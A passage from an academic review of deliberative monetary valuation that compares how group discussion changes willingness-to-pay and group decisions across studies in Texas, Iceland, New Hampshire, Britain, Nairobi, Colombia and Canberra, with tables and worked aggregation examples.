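The largest exercise of this kind was a series of deliberative polls that eight electric utilities serving Texas ran between 1996 and 1998, using a method the political scientist James Fishkin had developed a few years earlier. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) describes how the polls worked. Each utility surveyed a random sample of customers by telephone, then brought about 175 to 250 of them to a town meeting, where they discussed the information they had been given in small groups and questioned panels of experts. Participants then answered the survey again. A committee of utility representatives and interest groups checked the questions and briefing materials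 for balance.

Customers said how much they would add to their monthly bill for each way of meeting future demand. Before the meetings, the median for renewable energy ranged from $1 to $5 across the utilities, and afterwards it ranged from $1.50 to $6.50. For energy efficiency, the median started at zero everywhere except El Paso and ended between $1 and $3. For fossil fuels and purchased power, it started at zero and, with one exception, stayed there. The meetings therefore raised what customers would pay for some options, but didn't make them more generous in general.

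When utilities in the same polls asked which option they should pursue first, the share of customers choosing renewable energy often fell after the meetings, sometimes dramatically, while the share choosing efficiency rose every time. Yet customers would still pay more for renewables than for efficiency. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 small-group discussions, think participants came to see efficiency as the better bargain now and renewables as an investment in cheaper clean power later. Discussion therefore appeared to weaken support for renewables when measured by the ranking alone and to strengthen it when measured by WTP alone.

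The polls also asked what customers valued, such as low cost, reliability and protecting the environment. These answers generally changed less than the choices between energy sources, roughly as one would expect if people kept their principles and learned more about how to apply them. In some polls, however, customers' concern for the lowest possible cost fell considerably.

Lehr and colleagues also noticed that people who had offered a lot tended to reduce the amount, while people who had offered little or nothing tended to raise it. They interpret this as learning about the true costs. But if answers contain random error, some of this shift would happen without any learning, because people with unusually high or low first answers will on average give less extreme second ones. Random error is a poorer explanation for the rise in the medians, or for the large increase in the share of customers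 who would pay at least something.

Involve's *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest* cites the Texas result, a rise of about 30% in the share of participating customers willing to pay extra for wind power, as evidence that they became more considerate of others. This may be true of some of them, but self-interest could also explain part of the rise. Customers strongly preferred power plants with steady running costs, and many talked about renewables as an investment.

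The polls had no comparison group that received the briefing materials but never met, so they can't separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion. But the same pattern appeared at eight meetings with different speakers, which makes it unlikely that one charismatic expert swayed the results. In Houston, the share of customers who wanted their utility to use more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76%, according to EDF, an American environmental group.

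Some evidence also suggests that the change lasted. More than a year after its town meeting, one utility asked the participants about a plan to charge every customer 25 to 50 cents a month for a wind farm. They found the charge acceptable and suggested that the company might do more. This was a fairly easy test, because the charge was well below what the typical participant had offered to pay. Lehr and colleagues treat the stated amounts as a guide to which options customers prefer, and warn that people pay less in practice than they say they will in surveys.

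### The direction of the change

The table sets the studies side by side. "Before and after" means that the researchers compared people with their own earlier answers.

| Study | Comparison | Payment question | Private figures after discussion | What the groups received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and colleagues, geese | 52 in groups, 51 interviewed | Extra tax each year for ten years | Lower | Information, time and discussion |
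| Lienhoop and MacMillan, wilderness | 53 in groups, 62 interviewed | Change in household expenses | Higher, for both WTP and WTA | Discussion, with the same folder as interviewees |
| Urama and Hodge, river basin | Before and after | WTP for a management scheme | Higher | Mostly information |
| Kenter and colleagues, marine sites | Before and after, 95 people | One-off donation of up to £40 | Lower | Information and discussion, then storytelling |
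| Dietz and colleagues, carbon dioxide | Groups and a survey | WTP to reduce emissions | No change | Structured discussion |
| Aanesen and colleagues, Ireland | Before and after | Choice experiment | Different preferences, more consistent | Information and discussion |
| Lehr and colleagues, electricity | Before and after, about 175 to 250 people per utility | Addition to the monthly bill | Higher for renewables and efficiency, mostly zero for other sources | Information and discussion |

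After discussion, the amounts individuals said they would pay rose in three of the seven studies, fell in two and did not change in one, while the choices in the Irish study showed no single direction. Based on these studies, we can't predict whether the amounts will rise or fall just from knowing that people will discuss a good before they price it.

### Consistency, certainty and protest

Researchers have more often agreed that answers become less noisy after discussion. Economists commonly check survey answers by measuring how much of the variation between people known characteristics, such as income and attitudes, can explain. If the answers are mostly guesses, those characteristics will explain very little. In the goose study they explained about 37% of the variation in the groups and 17% in the interviews. In Iceland they explained 53% of the variation in WTA in the groups and 3% in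 the interviews. Including the greater precision in Nigeria and the more consistent choices in Ireland, four studies support this finding.

This is the best evidence that discussion improves private answers, but it has limits. The Icelandic model for the groups used only 22 people, and the researchers found no significant model for WTP. Predictable answers also aren't necessarily fair. Income was one of the two characteristics that explained the Icelandic groups' figures, with richer participants asking for more compensation. An economist will count this as a sign of validity, because people with more money should put a higher price on the same loss. Someone who objects to WTP because it gives richer people more influence will see that discussion made the link between income and value clearer in this case.

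The results on certainty are mixed. In the goose study, about 75% of the interviewees' answers were "definitely pay" or "definitely not pay", compared with 55% at the first group meeting and 64% at the second. Discussion seems to have made people less sure, but one interviewee later admitted avoiding the uncertain options for fear of prolonging the interview, so some of the definite answers may have been given to save time. When Kenter and colleagues asked participants directly, they said they were more confident in their workshop answers than in their survey answers, and thought that decision-makers should use the deliberated values. These results are compatible if discussion shows people that a question is difficult and also leaves them feeling that they have dealt with it properly.

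More recent work in Scotland suggests that participants can prefer discussion to a survey and still not want decisions to rest on the amounts individuals say they would pay. *Participant perceptions of different forms of deliberative monetary valuation* (2024), by Ainscough, Kenter and colleagues, compared two kinds of deliberative valuation for marine planning in the Clyde estuary. Participants saw values from a democratic group process as a more legitimate basis for decisions than individual preferences formed through deliberation.

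In Iceland, protest answers were less common in the groups (3.8%, or two people) than in the interviews (16.1%, or ten people). Group members were also less likely to leave the open question about money blank (23% compared with 37%). Bunse and colleagues cite Szabó's 2011 biodiversity study for the same benefit.

Fewer protests could mean that discussion answered people's objections, or that people who object to putting a price on nature chose not to attend. Of the 82 people the Icelandic researchers recruited for the groups, 29 declined or failed to appear. The interviews had an even lower response rate, with 62 completed out of 191 approaches, but refusing an interview in a park is weak evidence of a person's views on environmental economics. If some protesters did change their answers, whether this is an improvement depends on why they were protesting. An objection to a particular tax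 may rest on a misunderstanding that a moderator can clear up, but an objection to trading wilderness for money doesn't rest on a misunderstanding.

The Icelandic researchers also classed 47% of interviewees as disengaged, for example because they seemed bored, hurried or overwhelmed, but only 6% of group members. The researchers who judged this behaviour also ran the sessions and knew which method each person was taking part in, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Group answers may be tidier simply because people in a meeting have set aside the time and read the folder. A survey that paid people to read for an hour might achieve much of the same effect.

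### Why there is no average effect

It would be convenient to combine these studies into one number, such as the percentage by which discussion raises or lowers WTP. A simple calculation shows the problem. In the goose study, definite offers at the second meeting were 0.29 times those in the interviews. In Iceland, mean WTP in the groups was 3.34 times that in the interviews. The usual way to average ratios is to take the geometric mean:

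√(0.29 × 3.34) ≈ 0.99

The average effect is almost exactly zero, which happens to match the result on carbon dioxide. But the average poorly describes two studies in which group figures differed from interview figures more than threefold.

The direction of the effect can differ even within one study. Between the two goose meetings, the mean amount that people would *definitely* pay rose by 22%, but this change was not statistically significant. The mean amount the same people would *probably* pay fell by 32%, a significant change. A reviewer who wanted a single number for that week's effect would have to choose between the two measures.

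The samples are also small, so one or two large offers can move a mean a long way. Among the 18 studies that Bunse and colleagues reviewed, those that combined market stalls with contingent valuation had a median of 64 participants, and those that combined citizens' juries with choice experiments had a median of 24. Only two of the 18 had considerably more than 100. In the goose study, the standard errors imply a 95% range for the mean definite offer of about £6 to £25 in the interviews and £2 to £7 in the groups. The interview mean was very probably higher, but the data can't show whether it was slightly higher or ten times as high.

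Larger samples would fix the imprecision but not the differences in design. Some groups met for an hour, while others attended several lessons. Researchers asked about taxes, donations, bills and compensation, and they used different comparisons. Wanek and colleagues found that even studies with the same purpose differ widely in design, and they call for a tested framework that would link purpose to design.

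What counts as success depends on the purpose of the discussion. A researcher who wants better-informed private preferences (preference economisation) should look for answers that are more stable and easier to explain, whether the price rises or falls. A researcher who wants judgements about what is right for everyone (preference moralisation) expects people to start answering a different question, as the carbon dioxide groups apparently did. In that case, the difference between the group and survey figures no longer measures how much discussion changed people's WTP, because only the survey figure is a WTP in the ordinary sense.

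## Experiments comparing group decisions with aggregated individual preferences

The studies in the previous section asked each person for a private figure after a discussion. Most theorists of deliberative valuation cared more about the group then settling on one answer, and a few experiments include that step. The researchers collect every member's preferences, combine them using an aggregation rule, and compare the result with the group's own decision.

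Researchers can learn different things depending on when they collect the individual preferences. If an aggregation rule applied to answers from before the discussion gives the group's decision, a poll would have produced the same result without a meeting. If the rule works only on answers from after the discussion, the meeting changed people's minds, but a private poll at the end could still have captured the outcome. If no rule works on either set of answers, deciding together presumably affected the outcome in some way beyond changing individual preferences.

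### Points and grades at the Palavas lagoons

The Palavas workshops made the simplest comparison, between individual answers before the discussion and the group's answer after it. A small invented example shows why discussion seemed to change much more under the points rule than under majority judgement. In it, five residents rank three benefits of a lagoon and also grade each one.

| | Flood protection | Clean water | Birdwatching |
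|---|---|---|---|
| **Residents 1 and 2** | 1st, high priority | 2nd, priority | 3rd, neutral |
| **Residents 3 and 4** | 2nd, priority | 1st, high priority | 3rd, neutral |
| **Resident 5** | 1st, high priority | 2nd, high priority | 3rd, neutral |
| **Total points** | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| **Median grade** | High priority | High priority | Neutral |

Under the points rule, a first place is worth three points, a second place two and a third place one, so flood protection wins by one point. Under majority judgement, flood protection ties with clean water. Sy and colleagues broke such ties by counting the grades above and below the median, but here each of the two benefits has two grades below the median and none above, so they remain tied.

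Suppose a conversation leads resident 5, who thinks both benefits are a high priority, to put clean water first. Clean water then overtakes flood protection by 13 points to 12, although every grade stays the same. Because the points rule makes people rank things they care about almost equally, small changes of mind can alter the result. People can also vote tactically under this rule. Resident 1, for example, could help flood protection by ranking clean water last. Sy and colleagues chose majority judgement partly because it is less open to tactical voting.

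Before the discussion, the two rules gave nearly the same result across all 31 participants in the analysis. Flood protection, water purification and nursery habitat took the first three places under both, and the next two benefits swapped places. The rules' results differed more within the small groups. For each group, the table shows how many of the six benefits it finally ranked highest had changed rank. It also gives Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree, from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

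| Group | Members | Changed rank, points rule | Tau, points rule | Changed rank, majority judgement | Tau, majority judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.87 | 1 of 6 | None (all tied) |
| 2 | 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.97 | 2 of 6 | None (all tied) |
| 3 | 4 | 6 of 6 | −0.33 | 4 of 6 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.47 or −0.47 | 3 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 0.60 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 of 6 | 0.60 | 1 of 6 | 0.85 |

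Sy and colleagues report 0.47 for group 4 in their table but −0.47 in their text. The positive figure would mean that the group kept most pairs of benefits in their earlier order, while the negative figure would mean that it reversed most of them.

The count of changed ranks also overstates the effect. In group 2, half the benefits changed rank, but the order hardly changed (tau = 0.97). A benefit can move up a place just because a tie above it disappears or another benefit drops out of the top six. The only undisputed reversal is in group 3, which had four members.

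These results cover only the six groups that reached agreement, because the researchers dropped the other two. Only about one in ten of the residents they approached took part.

Sy and colleagues note that the small changes under majority judgement could be seen as a reason to use that rule and skip the discussion. They resist this, partly because participation is also supposed to make decisions more transparent. Their data can't settle the matter, because without private answers from after the discussion, it is unclear whether the groups persuaded their members or the members accepted a joint ranking that few of them privately shared.

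### Trade-offs in a New Hampshire watershed

A larger study in the United States collected the missing answers. Mavrommati, Borsuk and Howarth asked residents of the upper Merrimack River watershed to weigh ten of its benefits against each other without using money (*A novel deliberative multicriteria evaluation approach to ecosystem service valuation*, 2016). Borsuk, Mavrommati and colleagues later used the results to compare possible futures for the region in 2100 (*Deliberative multiattribute valuation of ecosystem services*, 2019).

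The researchers recruited 217 volunteers and invited 96 who roughly matched the state's population by age, sex, income and political affiliation. Sixty-seven came to one of four full-day workshops in September 2015 and formed 11 panels of five to seven people. They spent the morning learning about the benefits and the task. In the afternoon each panel met in its own room with a professional facilitator, and scientists were available to answer questions.

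The ten benefits fell into three domains:

- **Land:** farmland, forest cover and forest suitable for maples
- **Climate:** relief from extreme heat, snow cover and mild days for recreation
- **Water:** fish habitat, coastal health, water supply and flood protection

The panels compared bundles with different amounts of these benefits, first within each domain and then across domains. Throughout the day, the researchers asked the panels to act as trustees for the people who would live in the watershed in 2100.

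The researchers converted each panel's choices into weights, which they could use to score any future:

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v* is the level of a benefit, on a scale from 0 for the worst of the futures under comparison to 1 for the best, and *w* is its weight. For land, the average weights were 0.51 for farmland, 0.40 for forest cover and 0.08 for maples. One future had the most farmland and the least forest, while another had the most forest and very little farmland. Both were equally good for maples. Their scores for land were:

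Farming future: (0.51 × 1) + (0.40 × 0) + (0.08 × 1) = 0.59

Forest future: (0.51 × 0.04) + (0.40 × 1) + (0.08 × 1) ≈ 0.50

On land alone, the average panel therefore preferred the farming future. Two panels gave forest cover more weight than farmland, which would have reversed the order.

All but one of the panels reached consensus on every task. The exception could not agree on the climate benefits or on how to weigh the three domains against each other. The weights were otherwise fairly similar. Nine of the 11 panels put farmland first among the land benefits, and water generally outweighed land and climate. *Understanding shared values formation using a deliberative multicriteria evaluation method* describes a follow-up in two other New Hampshire watersheds, where all eight panels reached consensus on four benefits, again with similar weights.

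This consistency is encouraging, because a panel's answer would be little use to a planner if the next panel might well give the opposite one. But all the panels were given much the same introduction, which could account for some of the similarity.

### Reconstructing the panels' decisions

Participants in the Merrimack workshops also stated their preferences individually, before and after the group discussions. *Comparing group deliberation to other forms of preference aggregation* (Murphy, Mavrommati and colleagues, 2017) combined these individual preferences for seven of the panels, using various aggregation rules, and compared the results with what each panel had agreed.

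For five of the seven panels, no rule applied to the earlier answers could have predicted the group's decision. From the later answers, Murphy and colleagues could reconstruct the decisions with consensual rules, which favour results with broad support, and with rank-based rules, which use each person's whole ranking, as the points rule does. They infer that individual preferences changed during the discussion and that the panels followed a broad consensus on the overall ranking, not just the majority's preference between each pair of options.

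The difference between a broad consensus and a pairwise majority is easy to miss. Suppose three members of a panel rank farmland first, snow second and fish third, while the other two rank snow first, fish second and farmland third. A majority of three to two prefers farmland to each of the others, so farmland wins every pairwise vote. The points rule gives a different winner:

Farmland: (3 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 11

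Snow: (3 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 12

Fish: (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7

Snow wins because nobody ranks it last. The New Hampshire panels' decisions looked more like this kind of compromise than a series of majority votes.

For most panels, the researchers found no rule that matched the decision to the earlier answers, though they had the same freedom to find one as with the later answers. This makes it less likely that the later answers fit only because the researchers tried many rules, which could have been a serious problem if they had tested only those answers. In the remaining two panels, a suitable rule could have predicted the decision without any discussion. The small number of panels is a bigger worry than the number of rules.

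*Comparing valuation methods* (Burford, 2018), a thesis on day-long workshops in New Hampshire's Great Bay watershed, also found that individual values shifted during deliberation and converged afterwards. The follow-up with eight panels took place in the same area, so the two studies may share data. Convergence would explain why the later answers are so easy to combine, since any reasonable rule will return a ranking that everyone shares. Burford concludes that deliberation reflects people's values more accurately than individual surveys do, but convergence is only evidence that people agree more, and they could have converged on a worse answer.

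The timing of the second survey is also a problem, because participants filled it in after their panel had settled on its answers. They may have repeated a position they had just helped to negotiate, either because the arguments had persuaded them or because they felt pressure to go along. A survey taken after the discussion but before the decision might have matched the decision less closely.

Most participants said they did not believe their preferences had substantially changed. The discussion may have changed their preferences without their noticing, or the changes may have been too small to seem substantial. Resident 5 in the Palavas example could truthfully have said the same after swapping the order of two high priorities, yet that swap was enough to flip the group's ranking. Several small shifts of this kind could make a panel's decision unpredictable from its members' earlier answers.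 Under either explanation, researchers can't find out whether a discussion mattered by asking people if they changed their minds, and have to ask for their preferences both before and after it.

### Five stages with divers and anglers

The British marine workshops included the private poll that was missing in New Hampshire, taken after each discussion and just before the group's decision. Kenter and colleagues followed 95 divers and sea anglers from an online survey into the workshops, but 45% of them gave a protest answer at some stage, and the analysis left them out. The remaining 52 people valued four hypothetical marine sites at each of five stages. These are the mean donations for a site:

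| Stage | Answer | Latest discussion | Mean | Change from stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual WTP, online | None | £8.86 | |
| 2 | Individual WTP | Information about marine life and protected areas | £9.22 | +4% |
| 3 | Fair price in the group | Same as stage 2 | £5.72 | −35% |
| 4 | Individual WTP | Stories about places and broader values | £7.28 | −18% |
| 5 | Fair price in the group | Same as stage 4 | £4.30 | −51% |

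Information and discussion hardly affected the private figure, which fell only after the storytelling session, by 21% from stage 2. The largest drops came when participants moved from private to group answers. The group's figure was 38% below the private figure in the first round and 41% below it in the second.

A private poll taken after the discussion would have overstated the group's figure by 60 to 70%, which seems to contradict the New Hampshire result. The gap may be partly due to the question, which had also changed, from what participants would donate themselves to what it would be fair to ask of divers and anglers. A keen diver who would give £15 might well think £5 is enough to ask of everybody, so she could give two different answers without changing her mind.

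Only about a third of the answers at the group stages were figures the group had agreed on. When a group could not agree, it voted, and members wrote down their own vote, not the result. These answers were individual opinions about a fair price, given after a group discussion. Much of the gap between the private and group figures therefore comes from comparing individuals' answers to two different questions.

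Other features of the design make the changes harder to interpret. The study had no control group that answered five times without discussion, so practice, tiredness or the passing months could explain part of the pattern. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of storytelling can't be separated from that of the earlier information session and group decision. The second round also used different sites from the first, to stop participants from repeating their earlier figures.

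The averages also leave out protesters, the participants who objected that the money should come from elsewhere, such as taxes. If discussion turned some participants into protesters, the averages omit one of its effects. The share of protesters rose from 15% in the online survey to 26% after the information session. Kenter and colleagues suggest that hearing the government's plans in detail put some anglers off, and that a few outspoken protesters may have encouraged others. In Iceland, by contrast, protests had been rarer in the groups than in the interviews.

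Even so, the workshops seem to have made people think harder about the sites. Online, 26% of participants said they had chosen an amount according to what protecting the particular site was worth, compared with 60 to 64% in the workshops. The type of seabed affected workshop offers for most habitats, but it had made almost no difference online, even though most participants knew the sea well. Bans on dredging and trawling also mattered more in the workshops.

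Kenter and colleagues report another result in favour of group values. They asked participants how far they agreed with 14 statements about the benefits they got from their favourite marine sites, such as feeling healthier or more connected to nature. These wellbeing scores did not predict private WTP at any stage, but they did predict answers at the group stages. In the paper's statistical model, a score one point higher on the five-point scale was associated with a fair price about a third higher. In the online survey, the same difference was associated with an increase of only about 1%.

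The researchers take this as a sign that group values may better reflect how much protection would improve people's lives. That is possible, but the groups were deciding what price would be fair to ask of every diver, and the answer should not depend much on how attached a voter is to the sea. The link between attachment and votes suggests that people were still drawing on their own experience. The result may also be less certain than it looks, because the model did not fully account for members who had agreed on a price all writing down the same number.

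A cleaner design would vary the question and the way of deciding separately. Álvarez-Farizo and Hanley (2006), in *Improving the Process of Valuing Non-Market Benefits*, moved in this direction with three-meeting workshops on water quality. Comparing participants' choices for themselves with their choices for the community shows the effect of taking a public point of view, and comparing their choices for the community with the group's vote shows the effect of deciding jointly. The workshops had only two groups of twelve, too few to measure either effect precisely. Álvarez-Farizo, Hanley and colleagues (2007), in *Choice modeling at the "market stall"*, likewise distinguished between choosing alone and choosing in a group setting, and between judging by one's own wellbeing and by collective criteria.

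Szabó's private fair-price question would serve the same purpose, but few studies use fair prices. Kenter and colleagues knew of only three other studies that combined discussion with a fair price, including Szabó's and one that Kenter and others published in 2011.

### A choice with a right answer

None of these experiments can show that a group's decision was better than the aggregated preferences, because there is no correct weight for farmland or correct price for a reef. Grillos (2019), in *Deliberation improves collective decisions*, avoided this problem by using a laboratory task with a right answer. The experiment involved 570 people in Nairobi, most of them from the low-income settlement of Kibera.

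Participants worked in teams of five and earned money for a shared pot by doing one of three computer tasks for ten minutes. The tasks were counting letters, moving sliders to a target number, and tapping the side of the screen an arrow pointed to. Everyone had practised all three, so Grillos knew which one would earn each team the most. Each team was randomly assigned to one of three procedures. Some teams received a task at random, others chose one by majority vote without having to discuss it, and the rest had to give reasons for their preferences and keep talking until they reached a consensus.

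The discussing teams picked their most profitable task 67% of the time, compared with 39% for the voting teams and about 30% for teams assigned a random task. The table divides the discussing and voting teams by their members' initial preferences.

| Members' first preferences | Voting teams that chose the best task | Discussing teams that chose the best task |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five preferred the best task | 5 of 7 | 9 of 12 |
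| Two preferred it, equal with another task | 5 of 11 | 6 of 9 |
| More members preferred another task | 4 of 18 | 9 of 15 |
| **All teams** | **14 of 36** | **24 of 36** |

By chance, more of the discussing teams than the voting teams began with a majority in favour of the right answer, but this hardly affects the result. If the discussing teams had started with the voting teams' mix of preferences and kept their own success rate in each row, 65% of them would still have chosen the best task. Discussion helped most where the initial preferences favoured a wrong answer, which is also where a poll taken beforehand would have done worst.

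Grillos thinks this was at least partly because people shared information. Participants were bad at judging their own ability. Fewer than 30% could guess their rank among the 15 people in a typical session to within one place, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Most of the reasons they gave each other were about how easy a task was, so someone who liked the sliders could learn that four teammates found them difficult.

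Members of discussing teams completed about five more items each than members of teams with a random task, which added a modest 25 shillings, or about 25 US cents, per person to the pot. They did not work significantly harder once Grillos adjusted for their ability, so most of the gain came from choosing the right task. Grillos had planned the main comparison of output in advance but later added the measure of whether teams chose the best task.

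This experiment provides stronger evidence of cause and effect than the environmental studies, but it concerns a different kind of decision. The teams already shared the goal of earning money and only needed to find the best way to reach it. Residents who disagree about farmland and forest may want different things even when they all know the same facts. The experiment therefore supports discussion as a way to pool knowledge, but it provides much less evidence about whether discussion helps people choose between goals.

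The experiment also combined discussion with a requirement to agree. No team had a structured discussion and then voted by majority, so Grillos can't say whether discussion alone would have been enough. The participants' later preferences suggest that it might have been. In the discussing teams, about 48% of members preferred the chosen task from the start, and another 31% switched to it by the end. If few of the first group changed their minds, nearly four in five members ended up preferring their team's choice, and a private vote then would have confirmed the decision in most teams.

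Not all of this switching was due to discussion. Grillos asked for the final preferences after the teams had done their task and learned their earnings, and up to a fifth of people in the other teams also switched to the task they had been doing. Some participants probably came to like a game after playing it for ten minutes.

### Polling after the discussion

The New Hampshire and Nairobi results make it plausible that a poll taken after a discussion can capture much of what a group would decide. In both, people's preferences had moved towards the group's answer, so their individual answers contained most of the information about it. This suggests that a council wanting considered public views could have residents meet, learn and argue without having to agree. Residents would then fill in private ballots, and the council would combine them by a rule it had announced beforehand.

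Such a procedure would let the council use every member's poll answers, whereas Sy and colleagues had to discard two groups for lack of agreement. It would also show the council how many people dissented, which a single agreed figure hides. The council would still have to pay for the meetings, and it would have to choose its aggregation rule carefully, since the New Hampshire decisions matched some rules better than others. It would need to word the question just as carefully. Asking residents what they are personally willing to pay could give a very different figure from asking what everyone should pay, as it did with the divers and anglers.

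It remains uncertain whether people would discuss the issue in the same way if they knew that a private ballot came at the end. Needing the others' consent gives participants a reason to listen to objections and look for arguments the others can accept. If they expect to vote alone, they can sit politely through the meeting and then write down the figure they came in with. Murphy and colleagues polled people who had already had to reach a consensus, so their result can't show how much of the change depended on that requirement. A direct test would randomly assign groups to end with either a joint decision or a private ballot on the same question, and then compare the answers.

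## Conformity, unequal voice and small samples in valuing groups

People who change their answers after a discussion may have heard good arguments or gone along with the others in the room. A private ballot can't fully show which happened, and neither can participants' own accounts, since most of the New Hampshire panel members had noticed little change in their preferences.

Researchers can look for signs of group pressure in the figures, though. *Group polarisation* is the tendency of a group to end up further in the direction its members already leaned, so it should move the average in a predictable direction. *Groupthink*, in which pressure to conform stops people from weighing objections properly, should make the valuations within each group more alike.

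### Fishermen on the Meta River

*Going along with the crowd?* (Vargas and Diaz, 2017) tested for both signs in Colombia. A project to keep the Meta River navigable all year would involve dredging and structures to trap sediment, which could harm fish and their breeding grounds. The researchers asked people how much they would pay in a monthly tax on their electricity bill for a programme to compensate for this harm by restoring habitat.

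The researchers interviewed about 100 small-scale fishermen individually. The local fishermen's association invited another 55, whom the researchers assigned at random to six discussion groups. A facilitator presented the project without giving an opinion, the fishermen discussed it, and each then answered anonymously. After a final round of discussion they could revise their answers, but only four did. The researchers also interviewed members of the general public in six towns along the river.

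| | Public, interviewed | Fishermen, interviewed | Fishermen, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 295 | 99 | 55 |
| **Mean WTP per month** | $3.34 | $3.23 | $6.09 |
| **Median WTP per month** | $1.86 | $1.90 | $4.29 |
| **Protecting wildlife and forests is worth contributing money to (1 to 5)** | 3.79 | 4.53 | 4.60 |

The fishermen in the groups offered about 77% more than those interviewed alone, after adjustment for age, education, income and attitudes. Vargas and Diaz then ran three tests for group effects.

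To test for polarisation, the researchers checked whether fishermen were already inclined to offer more than other people. The interviewed fishermen offered almost exactly the same amount as the public, so there seemed to be no existing inclination for discussion to strengthen.

For the other tests, the researchers made artificial groups, which had never met, from randomly chosen fishermen who had been interviewed. If the real groups had put pressure on their members, answers should have varied less within them than within the artificial groups. The average variance was 8.35 in the real groups and 9.72 in the artificial ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If something common to all the meetings, such as the presentation, had steered everyone to one figure, the six groups' averages should have been unusually close together, but they weren't.

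The tests are too weak to support Vargas and Diaz's conclusion that decisions should use the higher figure. With only six groups, even a fairly strong group effect could go undetected. The polarisation test also covered only the amounts offered, and the last row of the table shows that fishermen were much keener than the public on the idea of contributing money. People in groups that nearly all favour paying may well talk each other into paying more, as the theory of polarisation predicts. Finally, the researchers did not randomly assign people to interviews or groups. The two samples had similar ages, incomes and attitudes, but people who accept an invitation from a fishermen's association may be more willing to support a collective scheme.

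### Awards in mock juries

Much larger experiments with juries give the best reason to worry. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service, in over 500 mock juries of about six people each. Jurors gave individual judgements before deliberating, and each jury then settled on a sum of money. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier judgements, an effect the researchers call a *severity shift*.

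They attribute it to a rhetorical asymmetry, meaning that arguments for a higher award have an advantage over arguments for a lower one. The figure will therefore rise even if no juror is timid and all of them listen sincerely.

A skewed distribution of the jurors' preferred awards could produce a similar shift. Suppose six jurors would award $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $1 million and $3 million. The median is $400,000 but the mean is $850,000, so a compromise that gives much weight to the highest award will probably end up above the median.

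Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that jurors setting punitive damages and respondents in contingent valuation surveys are doing much the same thing. Both express an attitude in dollars, and dollar answers vary far more than other measures of the same attitude. If they are right, a group that has to price a marsh has no firmer basis for its figure than a jury does.

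However, juries differ from valuation workshops in important ways. A jury has to agree on one sum, has no facilitator, and decides what somebody else must pay. Workshop participants usually discuss a payment that they and their neighbours would make, so those who want a lower figure also have a good argument.

*Valuing the cultural services of a forest protected area in Southwestern China* (Chen, Sloggy and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of argument in online discussions about an annual pass to the Fanjing Mountain nature reserve. Participants recognised that free entry would leave the reserve short of money and perhaps overcrowded, but also that 1,000 yuan would be too much for many local people. Both low and high answers moved towards 200 and 500 yuan. When the British divers and anglers went from making private offers to considering a fair price, their figures fell.

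A valuing group therefore has no general tendency to raise the price, but it may still shift predictably towards whichever side has the easier argument on a given topic. Vargas and Diaz cite James Fishkin's point that if a regular pattern of group psychology predicts how opinion will move, nobody can credit the movement to the better argument.

### Who does the talking

Group discussion is supposed to correct the advantage that willingness to pay (WTP) gives people with money. Vargas and Diaz point out that the ability to speak can be as unevenly distributed as the ability to pay.

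Vargas (2015), in *Valoración monetaria deliberativa*, measured how evenly people spoke at a six-hour forum on protecting tropical dry forest in northern Colombia. The 39 participants discussed a local tax that would pay landowners to conserve 1,400 hectares. They met in five groups of seven or eight, so an equal share of the talking would have been about 13% each. On average, the five recognised community leaders each took 25% of the turns in their group and 30% of the speaking time, while the other participants each took 11% of both. More educated participants did not speak significantly more often, but they gave more of the reasons. Sex and income made no clear difference.

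The leaders spoke for longer, but Vargas did not test whether people moved towards the leaders' views. About a third of the participants raised their WTP, a third lowered it and the rest kept it the same, so the group did not shift in one direction overall. The average number of reasons people gave for their answers rose from 1.1 to 1.9, and more people mentioned future generations after the discussion. But it is hard to tell whose reasons these were. If a leader supplies most of the arguments, several people may repeat the same one, and a researcher who counts reasons will then treat the repetition as evidence that the public is better informed.

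### Closer votes, unchanged values

People can move towards an agreement without coming to share the values behind it. *Agreeing to pay under value disagreement* (Lo 2013) describes an example from a one-day forum in Canberra in July 2010, where 24 people discussed how Australia should price carbon emissions. They heard four expert presentations and talked in three small groups. Before and after the forum, they ranked four policies, stated their monthly willingness to pay, and rated 22 statements about climate change, government and markets.

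Lo analysed the ratings with *Q methodology*, which looks for correlations between people instead of between questions. People who rate the statements similarly form a cluster, and the researcher describes the outlook they share. Lo found three clusters: people who trusted markets to cut emissions under government targets, people who wanted direct regulation, and people who doubted that humans were changing the climate.

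After the discussion, first-choice votes for a carbon tax rose from 12 to 16, although one person had ranked three options joint first. Two sceptics who had refused to state a willingness to pay now offered some money. Participants' views moved slightly closer together, as the average correlation between two participants' ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.60. But all three outlooks remained, and support for them did not change significantly.

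The two sceptics changed most. One sceptic's correlation with the outlook favouring regulation rose from −0.31 to +0.50, although that person remained attached to scepticism. Both still ranked no carbon price as their first or second choice, so their offers of money had become less consistent with their values.

Lo acknowledges that a mainstream economist might blame group pressure for this, but instead attributes it to the participants finding terms that people with different values could accept. In one discussion they began to describe the carbon tax as "Medicare for the environment", after Australia's public health insurance. The sceptics also mostly kept their scepticism in the 22 ratings, which they could have given up too if they had only wanted to seem agreeable. But the forum had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, and Lo's explanation depends heavily on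 two people.

Votes on a carbon tax showed growing agreement, but the ratings were as divided as before, so a researcher's conclusion about public agreement would depend on which measure they collected. A developer who trained an AI model on the participants' policy choices could not assume that the model had captured what they valued.

### Who comes to the meeting

Discussion can only change the minds of people who take part, and they may differ from everyone else. Chen and colleagues could examine this because they had answers from 1,264 people before inviting them all to a discussion on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Only 196 joined and completed the second questionnaire, and the researchers could match 135 of them to their earlier answers. People who had lived near the reserve were more likely to join, and people with a degree were less likely to.

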